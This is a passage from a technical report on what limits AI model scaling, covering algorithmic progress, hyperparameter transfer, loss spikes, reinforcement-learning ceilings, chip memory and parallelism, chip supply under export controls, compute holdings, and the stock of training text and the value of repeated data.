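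Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, and got a multiplier of 352 for the transformer. Correcting how developers split compute between parameters and tokens gave a further multiplier of 3.7. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, which wastes more compute as budgets grow. Together, the transformer and the corrected split made up 88% (on a logarithmic scale) of the 3,360-fold progress since 2012 that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. For a developer using only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be as low as 20-fold.

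The 352 figure is uncertain because it extrapolates from very small models, and a modest error in either slope would change it greatly. Researchers have also tuned transformers far more than LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The main finding is more certain, since the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the progress that was accounted for when the slope gap was changed by 25% in either direction.

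There is less agreement about which other methods belong in this group. Gundlach and colleagues treated the saving from a mixture of experts as a constant factor of two, but Chen and colleagues cite scaling laws in which its advantage over a dense model grows with the training budget. Their own results on adding layers partway through training are further evidence that a design change can steepen the scaling curve.

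If improvements depend on scale, a shortage of compute does more harm than the scaling law implies. It delays larger models, makes existing methods less effective, and makes better ones harder to recognize in small tests. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the bias in measurements of progress is nevertheless small if companies compare successive models often. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so its new methods seem about three times as efficient. Tested at 10²⁵ FLOP, they might be 2.5 times as efficient. Most of the gain in this example would therefore survive if compute stopped growing, but Davidson asks companies to publish real numbers.

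### Settings that fail in wider networks

Developers also enlarge models by widening their layers, but this changes which learning rate works best. The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the parameters. If it is too low, training takes too long, and if it is too high, the loss stops falling or shoots up. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports an experiment in which the best rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results in the widest.

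A simple network with one hidden layer shows why. It turns an input x into (V·U)x, where U and V are lists of n numbers and n is the width. In the standard setup, the numbers in U start at a size of about 1 and those in V at about 1/√n, which keeps the first output moderate at any width. With a learning rate of 1, the first training step adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ depends on the error. The new output then contains the term θ(U·U)x. U·U is a sum of n squares that average about 1, so it is close to n, and the step changes the output in proportion to the width. The same step therefore has about 32 times as much effect at a width of 8,192 as at 256.

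Dividing V's learning rate by n turns this term into θ(U·U)x/n, which is about θx at any width. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, applies this kind of correction throughout a network, giving each type of layer the right starting values and learning rate for its width. A developer can then find the best settings on a small model and copy them to a large one.

*Tensor Programs V* tuned settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used μP to transfer them to one with 6.7 billion, which then beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The search took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. Without μP, some wide transformers did worse than narrower ones, and tuning the learning rate for each width did not close the gap with μP. Someone who saw only the results without μP might have concluded that widening had reached its limit.

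μP doesn't cover everything. Settings that guard against overfitting do not transfer, and for changes in depth or in the length of training the evidence is experimental, without the theory that supports transfer across width. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, also found preliminary signs that models trained with μP make better use of their parameters.

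Even with good settings, the loss sometimes jumps without warning during long training runs, which developers call a loss spike. Google had about 20 of them while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, according to *COPUS* (2026). Each time, its engineers returned to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had set it off. In total, they lost roughly 2,000 steps of work. Meta had similar trouble with its OPT model and restarted with a lower learning rate.

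One cause of loss spikes is Adam, the optimizer that most language-model developers have used. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of how large its recent gradients have been (a gradient measures how much changing the parameter would change the loss). If conditions change suddenly, for instance because the developer enlarges the batch of text used in each step and raises the learning rate to match, the average lags behind and the next few steps are too big. *COPUS* attributes spikes that occur when the batch size changes to this lag, but many spikes happen at other times. *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes* (2024) lists several competing explanations, including long texts and abnormal attention, and says the causes are still under intense discussion.

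*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, distinguishes narrow spikes, which pass within a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can lower a model's test scores almost to chance. Ling's developers could not eliminate spikes, so they skipped the affected update and put the same text back into the training data later. This worked, which suggests that the text is often harmless in itself and causes trouble only when the optimizer is in a particular state. So far, instability has wasted developers' time and compute but has not set a maximum size for models.

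### Where reinforcement learning levels off

RL curves have a different shape from pretraining curves. The largest published study of them is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, and a program checked the answers. Every 100 steps, Khatri and colleagues measured how often the model solved 1,000 other problems from the same collection. The success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

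R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the initial success rate, C is the compute spent on RL, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its longest run, then continued the run to 100,000. The curve predicted that the pass rate would level off at 0.645, and it levelled off near 0.65. A power law of the kind used for pretraining, fitted to the same half, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

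With the B of 1.7 from that RL run, the model has made 76% of its total gain at twice C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid, which leaves almost nothing to gain from more compute. In pretraining, by contrast, every tenfold increase in compute removes only about a third of the remaining reducible loss, so the gains are slower but continue.

The ceiling depended on the training recipe. In one experiment, computing the model's last layer with more precise arithmetic raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. RL systems use one program to generate attempts and another to learn from them, and rounding makes the two compute slightly different probabilities for each token. The learning rule divides one probability by the other, so small differences corrupt the training signal. The starting recipe also became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the attempts were running over the length limit.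 Larger batches and longer attempts slowed progress at first but led to higher ceilings, so a short trial would have wrongly favoured smaller batches and shorter attempts.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL. Removing one component at a time hardly changed the ceiling and mainly affected speed, so no single component seems to set the ceiling once the others are in place. But a larger model, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. Since the formula holds only for a fixed model and set of problems, the ceiling A is a limit of one combination of model, data and method, and is little evidence of what RL could achieve with others.

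Later results make even that kind of ceiling harder to detect. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the curve flattens only late in training, at compute levels that most developers never reach. Several research groups in 2026 instead used a formula with no ceiling, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score, although a success rate cannot exceed 100%. This formula and the one with a ceiling both fitted the observed runs almost perfectly. In mathematics, both remained reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but their predictions for coding and planning were less accurate. A developer partway up the curve therefore cannot tell from the fit alone how close the ceiling is.

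The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a different concern, that RL yields little information per unit of compute. In pretraining, every token of text provides a correction. In Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, the model could write up to about 14,000 tokens before it learned whether its answer was right. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when both outcomes are equally likely. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the average verdict carries 0.08 bits. There is also an 85% chance that all 16 attempts at such a problem fail, in which case the model learns nothing from them, because the method works by comparing better attempts with worse ones.

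The count is right, but some bits are more useful than others. Many of the corrections in pretraining concern arbitrary choices of wording, while a verdict on an answer bears directly on the ability the developer wants. Estimates of the RL compute used for DeepSeek's R1-Zero range from 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to Khatri and colleagues, to a fifth. Either way, the model's gains on competition problems took little compute compared with pretraining. However, it could already solve some of those problems before RL began. The argument from the count is strongest for tasks at which a model almost never succeeds, since each success then takes many failed attempts.

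How much a model learns from a failed attempt also depends on the training method. Wang and colleagues made failures useful by training the network on a question that could be answered from any attempt, successful or not. Their robots learned from scratch in simulation, so the technique may not carry over to language models. For future work, Khatri and colleagues suggest scoring the intermediate steps of a solution as well as its final answer. That would give the model several corrections per attempt, but checking the steps would take more compute.

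## How have chip memory and chip supply capped training?

Chip memory limited the size of neural networks long before they reached billions of parameters. AlexNet, whose win in the 2012 ImageNet contest began the current wave of deep learning, had about 60 million parameters. It did not fit on one graphics card (GPU), so Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton split it across two, each with 3 GB of memory, and trained it for five to six days. They wrote that the main limits on its size were the memory on available GPUs and how long they were willing to train it.

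Engineers have since learned to spread one model over thousands of chips, so the memory of a single chip no longer limits model size. The limit now is how many chips a developer can get and how long it can afford to run them.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

A finished model needs about two bytes of memory per parameter, but training usually takes about sixteen. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) explained the difference in *ZeRO*. Training with the Adam optimizer keeps five numbers for every parameter, three of them in a more precise 32-bit format:

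| Number in memory | Bytes per parameter | Total for 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter (16-bit) | 2 | 350 GB |
| Gradient (16-bit) | 2 | 350 GB |
| Precise copy of the parameter (32-bit) | 4 | 700 GB |
| Running average of the gradient (32-bit) | 4 | 700 GB |
| Running average of the squared gradient (32-bit) | 4 | 700 GB |
| All five | 16 | 2.8 TB |

The precise copy is needed because a single update is often so small that rounding to 16 bits would erase it. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same count.

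When OpenAI trained GPT-3, Nvidia's V100 chips had at most 32 GB of memory each, so a model of that size needed at least 88 of them. With the 80 GB version of the next chip, the A100, it would have needed 35.

Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, until the backward pass uses them. For GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the five numbers stored for each parameter take 24 GB in total. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that its activations take another 60 GB when it trains on 32 texts at a time, each about 1,000 tokens long. Developers can cut this to about 8 GB by storing only some activations and recomputing the rest. The recomputation amounts to a second forward pass, which adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, or 33% more compute.

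### Spreading a model over many chips

The oldest way to use many chips is data parallelism, in which every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch of text. The chips then average their gradients, so all the copies make the same update. This makes training faster but saves no memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that data parallelism ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters on 32 GB chips, since the five numbers stored for each parameter alone then take 22 GB. The method also can't use more chips than there are texts in the batch, and beyond a certain size, larger batches make training less efficient.

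Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a different group of layers. Done naively, it leaves most chips idle, because the second chip has nothing to do until the first has finished. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) reduced the waiting in *GPipe* by cutting each batch into smaller pieces. As soon as the first chip has passed one piece on, it starts on the next. With K chips and M pieces, each chip is idle for this fraction of the time:

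(K − 1)/(M + K − 1)

Splitting the batch into 32 pieces, instead of processing it in one, cuts the share of time that eight chips are idle from 88% to 18%. In Huang and colleagues' test, going from two chips to eight made training 3.5 times as fast with 32 pieces, but only 1.3 times as fast with one.

Huang and colleagues found that the largest transformer that fit in memory grew from 282 million parameters on one 16 GB chip to 83.9 billion on 128 chips. They tested only whether a model of that size would fit, and the largest model they reported training had 6 billion parameters.

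Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) developed a simple version for transformers in *Megatron-LM*. Part of each transformer layer multiplies its input by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function to every result, and multiplies by a second matrix B. With two chips, each takes half the columns of A. Each result depends on only one column of A, so each chip can compute half the results and apply the function without exchanging data. Each chip then multiplies its results by the matching rows of B, and the chips add their partial answers.

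If A were split by rows instead, the chips would have to exchange data earlier, to add their partial results before applying the function. Even the better arrangement needs two exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so it works well only over very fast links. When Rajbhandari and colleagues ran a 40-billion-parameter model this way across two servers, the chips reached less than 5% of their peak speed. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server.

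Shoeybi and colleagues combined model parallelism, which splits a model across chips, with data parallelism, which trains copies of the model on different data. One V100 chip could train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained one with 8.3 billion on 512 chips by splitting each of 64 copies across eight chips. Each chip ran at 76% of the speed of a chip training alone.

ZeRO removes the duplication in data parallelism. If 64 chips each hold all five numbers for every parameter, 63 of the 64 copies are redundant. ZeRO divides the numbers among the chips, a technique known as sharding, in up to three stages. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters, ordinary data parallelism needs 120 GB on every chip. Sharding the optimizer's three 32-bit numbers cuts this to 31 GB, and sharding the gradients as well cuts it to 17 GB. Neither stage increases the data that chips must exchange. In the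 third stage, each chip also keeps only a 64th of the parameters and fetches the others as it reaches each layer. This cuts the memory per chip to 1.9 GB but increases communication by half.

Together these methods let a developer train a model of almost any size by adding chips. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that a model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 TB of memory, or 16 GB on each of 1,024 chips. But they estimated that training it on those chips would take more than a year.

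Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that a single V100 would take 288 years to train GPT-3. The 88 chips needed to hold the model in memory would take more than three years, even if they lost no time to communication. About 1,000 chips would take three and a half months.

Narayanan and colleagues then combined tensor parallelism within servers, pipeline parallelism between them, and data parallelism across the cluster. They ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s at 52% of peak speed and estimated that full training would take about three months. About 200 A100s would have had enough memory to store sixteen bytes per parameter, so the team needed more than 90% of the chips for speed rather than memory.

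### Bottlenecks in making AI chips

The number of chips a developer can buy depends on a supply chain with several stages. A foundry prints logic dies, which do the arithmetic, on silicon wafers. Memory manufacturers stack memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then mounts the logic dies and HBM side by side on an interposer, a base with thousands of very fine wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

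The stage of chip production with the least capacity limits output. If that stage is packaging, new packaging plants raise output only until HBM or logic dies run short.

Packaging was the bottleneck in the 2023 shortage. That September, the chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes and packages Nvidia's chips, said the company lacked packaging capacity rather than chips. TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' demand, and he expected its expansion to end the shortage in about a year and a half.

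By 2026 memory was scarce as well. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reported in June that shortages of memory and packaging were growing. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause.

Higher prices show that demand has outgrown supply, but not which stage is responsible. The delay may come after the chips are finished. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at an industry forum in October also named electricity, construction speed and funding as constraints. The binding constraint for the industry as a whole in late 2026 is therefore uncertain, but the evidence points clearly to HBM for Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips.

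### Chinese developers under export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it also restricts sales of the machines that make them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip for Chinese customers. As Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, the H800 met the rules because Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips in a server from 900 to 400 GB per second. The H800 did the arithmetic used in AI training about as fast as the H100. In October 2023 the United States banned sales of the H800 to China as well.

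DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s. The model is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Counting only the active parameters, the rule C ≈ 6ND gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.66 million GPU-hours, or 54 days on the whole cluster. At the same speed, a dense model with 671 billion parameters would have taken nearly three years.

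Because the links were slow, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, which exchanges data several times in every layer. Instead it divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and distributed the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Each token then had to travel to the chips that held its experts, and without further changes this communication would have taken about as long as computation.

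DeepSeek's engineers scheduled communication and arithmetic to happen at the same time, which required every chip to keep two copies of its parameters. They also sent each token to at most four servers, since links between servers were less than a third as fast as links inside them. Even so, 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip handled communication instead of arithmetic.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic and halves the memory needed for those numbers. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers, and in one test this caused errors of nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the running sums to more precise circuits after every 128 additions. In trial runs on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic.

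These methods let DeepSeek get more from a restricted supply of chips, but most would also help a developer with many more chips. They therefore reduce the damage export controls do to DeepSeek without removing its disadvantage.

Chinese chips have not yet filled the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will sell 5.9 million much faster ones. In H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power on paper, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei will therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power, or roughly 25 times less according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

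Huawei's products for 2026 show how a shortage of HBM can affect chip design:

| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| HBM made in China | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half of these chips use memory with 1.6 TB per second of bandwidth, compared with 4 TB per second for the version of the same chip with HBM. Huawei intends the slower version for reading users' prompts, which needs less data from memory for each calculation. Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. Demand in China is still so strong that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

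More memory would not be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. By then, the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will be starting to limit it more than memory does. Its foundry, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, because export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories made in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

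Smaller dies also suit SMIC's manufacturing, because defects are scattered across a wafer and the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area. Huawei's main chip in 2025 used two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. Its successor, which relies much more on SMIC, uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres. If 30% of the larger dies worked, about 48% of the smaller ones would.

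The shortage is visible in the size of data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They estimated its electrical capacity from the cooling equipment in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site held 113,000 chips, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). This is about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

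By the end of November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page put the American site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%. Even at the top of the confidence interval, the share would be less than 10%.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Several companies share Colossus 2, so its size does not show how much computing power any one American developer has. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, described a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a much larger site using only Chinese chips. But Z.ai had switched on only part of it, and Chinese chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's.

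Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts their access to foreign cloud computing at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds Huawei's entire output for the year, so counting only Chinese factories or data centres understates the computing power Chinese developers can use.

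A change in US policy could raise the limit much faster than new factories could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that 3 million H200s (a later Nvidia chip) exported to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Export controls are a practical limit for only some developers. They have not stopped Chinese developers from training larger models. On paper, Horinger has 40 times the computing power of DeepSeek's cluster and could repeat V3's pretraining in less than two days. But the controls keep Chinese developers behind competitors who can buy Nvidia's best chips freely. China has plentiful electricity, so a developer there can be short of chips while an American competitor has chips but is waiting for a power connection. The effect on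 the world's largest models is probably small, because in a shortage Nvidia can sell other customers the chips it is barred from selling in China.

### Who has the chips, and what they use them for

Even developers who can buy chips freely have only part of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install after sale. Its estimates for the five developers with the most compute are rough, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta, because Google and Meta also use AI chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google uses them to serve cloud customers.

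| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | just under 2 million | about 12% |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% |
| Meta's AI lab | about 1 million | about 7% |
| Anthropic | at least 1 million | at least 6% |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | about 4% |

Together they had less than half of the total. If chips take six months to install, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running, which raises OpenAI's share to 14%.

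A final training run, the one that produces the finished model, uses a small part of a large developer's compute. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 30 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, would take about 81 million GPU-hours at the speed DeepSeek achieved per chip. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could supply almost 15 billion GPU-hours in a year, so the run would use about 0.5% of a year's supply.

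Serving users and running experiments take much of the rest. A single study of reinforcement learning by Khatri and colleagues took about a seventh as many GPU-hours as all of DeepSeek-V3's training. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 covers the official training run, at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, but not earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and training compute went to experiments rather than to the final training of released models.

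A developer short of chips could therefore still train a much larger model by taking chips from its users and researchers. This would cost it revenue and slow the search for better methods, which is a reason to keep the final training run small. It can also rent chips from a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

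The leading developers have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total and kept growing at those relative rates, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, their computing power could grow hardly any faster than the world's chip supply.

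## Can developers run out of training data?

Developers need enough text as well as enough chips. For years, enough text seemed easy to find because the standard advice was to use extra compute mainly to make models larger. Kaplan and colleagues published a rule in 2020 under which a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many training tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was three times the size of GPT-3, yet both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

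### The rule that made text scarce

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues replaced this rule with one that needs far more text. They estimated the best split of compute in three ways: by training models of fixed size for different lengths of time, by comparing model sizes at nine fixed compute budgets, and by fitting the scaling law to all the results. With each method, they found that the best model size grows roughly as the square root of compute, so parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested the rule by training Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on most benchmarks with about the same compute, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text.

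The gap between the two rules widens as compute increases. A run with 100,000 times GPT-3's compute would need 19 times as much text under the 2020 rule and 316 times as much under the 2022 rule.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked out why the two studies disagreed. They analysed more than 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started from settings close to those of Kaplan and colleagues and changed them step by step. The table gives the exponent a in N ∝ C^a, where 0.5 means that parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion.

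| Setup | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Close to that of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the learning-rate warmup | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning rate's decline to the length of the run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with no decline | 0.50 |

The important errors were all worst in the smallest models, so they changed the slope of the trend. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the compute of the last layer, which turns the network's result into token probabilities. This omission underestimates the compute by about 10% in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.57 billion tokens, which is more than some small models should train on in total. With half a million tokens in every batch, the small models got only a few hundred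 updates. Correcting the way the learning rate declined later in training, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, made little difference.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the supply of public human text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised it in 2024. Google's search index holds about 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, Villalobos and colleagues estimated a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

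Much of that text is too low in quality to help a model. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers can use 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates. They also judged that training on the usable part several times works like having three to five times as much text. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised work, puts the usable stock, adjusted for repetition, at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The unique text in that stock is perhaps 60 to 100 trillion tokens.

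Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and gave them equal weight. The first projection assumed training sets would keep growing 2.4-fold a year, as they had since 2010. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and at that rate a training set would reach 300 trillion in about three and a half years. The second projection was based on how fast compute could grow. The median date at which a single training run would use the whole stock was 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. In the first version of the paper, they had expected high-quality English text to run out by 2024.

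Later work has raised more doubts about how much text is usable than about how much exists. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most open datasets, contained 240 trillion tokens from before 2023. Villalobos and colleagues had estimated 130 trillion, with an upper bound of 260 trillion. But DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered version of the archive, keeps only 3.8 trillion. Even four passes through it would not supply the 20 trillion tokens that a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters needs.

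New text will not close the gap between data and compute soon. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites annual growth of 3% for web text and fourfold for pretraining compute.

### How large a model the stock could train

At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, training it would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 8,000 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. More generally, if D is the stock of text and r is the number of tokens per parameter, the text runs out at

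C = 6D²/r

Epoch AI's interval for the stock runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Because D is squared, this tenfold range in tokens becomes a hundredfold range in compute, from 3 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Developers would run out of text at a lower compute budget with a mixture of experts than with a dense model. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) found that as the number of experts rises, the compute-optimal model has fewer active parameters and trains on more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that the best number of active parameters fell as models used a smaller share of their parameters per token, at all five compute budgets it tested. At 100 tokens per active parameter instead of 20, the text would run out at 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At Trinity Large's ratio of 1,300, it would run out at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but developers choose such high ratios partly to make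 a model cheaper to run.

Inactive parameters can increase the need for text too. In the experiments of *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting both active and inactive parameters, and fell when models had fewer tokens per parameter. Performance on tasks that depend on memorized facts kept improving as models gained parameters.

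### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much a developer gains by using the same text again. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes through 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion. To describe such results they replaced the number of tokens in the scaling law with an effective number:

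D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes over a corpus are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are equivalent to one pass over 10.5 times as much. Further passes can never raise this multiple above 16.

This formula allows repetition to become useless but not harmful, whereas real models overfit when they repeat a text too often. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore treated repeated tokens as fresh and added a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form the penalty is

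P · R · N/U

where P is a fitted constant and N is the number of parameters. Overfitting thus gets worse with more repeats, a larger model or a smaller corpus.

Lovelace and colleagues used a more flexible version of their formula to choose a model size and number of passes over the data, given 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the resulting model reached a perplexity of 17.7 (lower is better). Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, which reached 19.3, and the ordinary scaling law gave 700 million and ten passes, which reached 20.4. This reverses the advice of Muennighoff and colleagues, who had favoured smaller models and more passes.

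Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats directly by finding how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about five passes at 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, this would take about 25 passes.

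Some of the conflict comes from what each study holds fixed. When Chai and Xiong trained every model on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes dropped from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. But when the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of passes hardly changed. The order of the text also matters. Repeating one portion several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out. That increase is larger than Chinchilla's entire loss on code from GitHub.

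Repeating training data harms a mixture of experts sooner than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the total number of training tokens fixed and reduced the number of unique ones. Dense models became noticeably worse at eight passes over the data, and mixtures of experts at four. The mixtures of experts still had lower loss up to 16 passes, but the dense models had lower loss at 32. The harm from repetition depended on total parameters, so additional experts apparently give a model more room to memorize.

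How often to repeat a text also depends on the price of new text. Bryant and Liu extended the scaling law to count unique examples separately from the total seen in training, so that a developer can divide a budget between data and compute. When data are free, the result matches the Chinchilla rule. As data become more expensive, the best plan shifts toward a smaller corpus and more passes over it. Their own training runs were small, but they also tested the formula on five sets of published language-model runs. In 16 of their 18 extrapolation tests, it had a lower error than any competing formula.

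### Learning more from the same text

Regularization, which discourages memorization, lets models benefit from more passes over the same data. The most common technique is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, but with weight decay about 30 times the usual strength, the loss kept falling as models grew, toward a predicted floor of 3.43.

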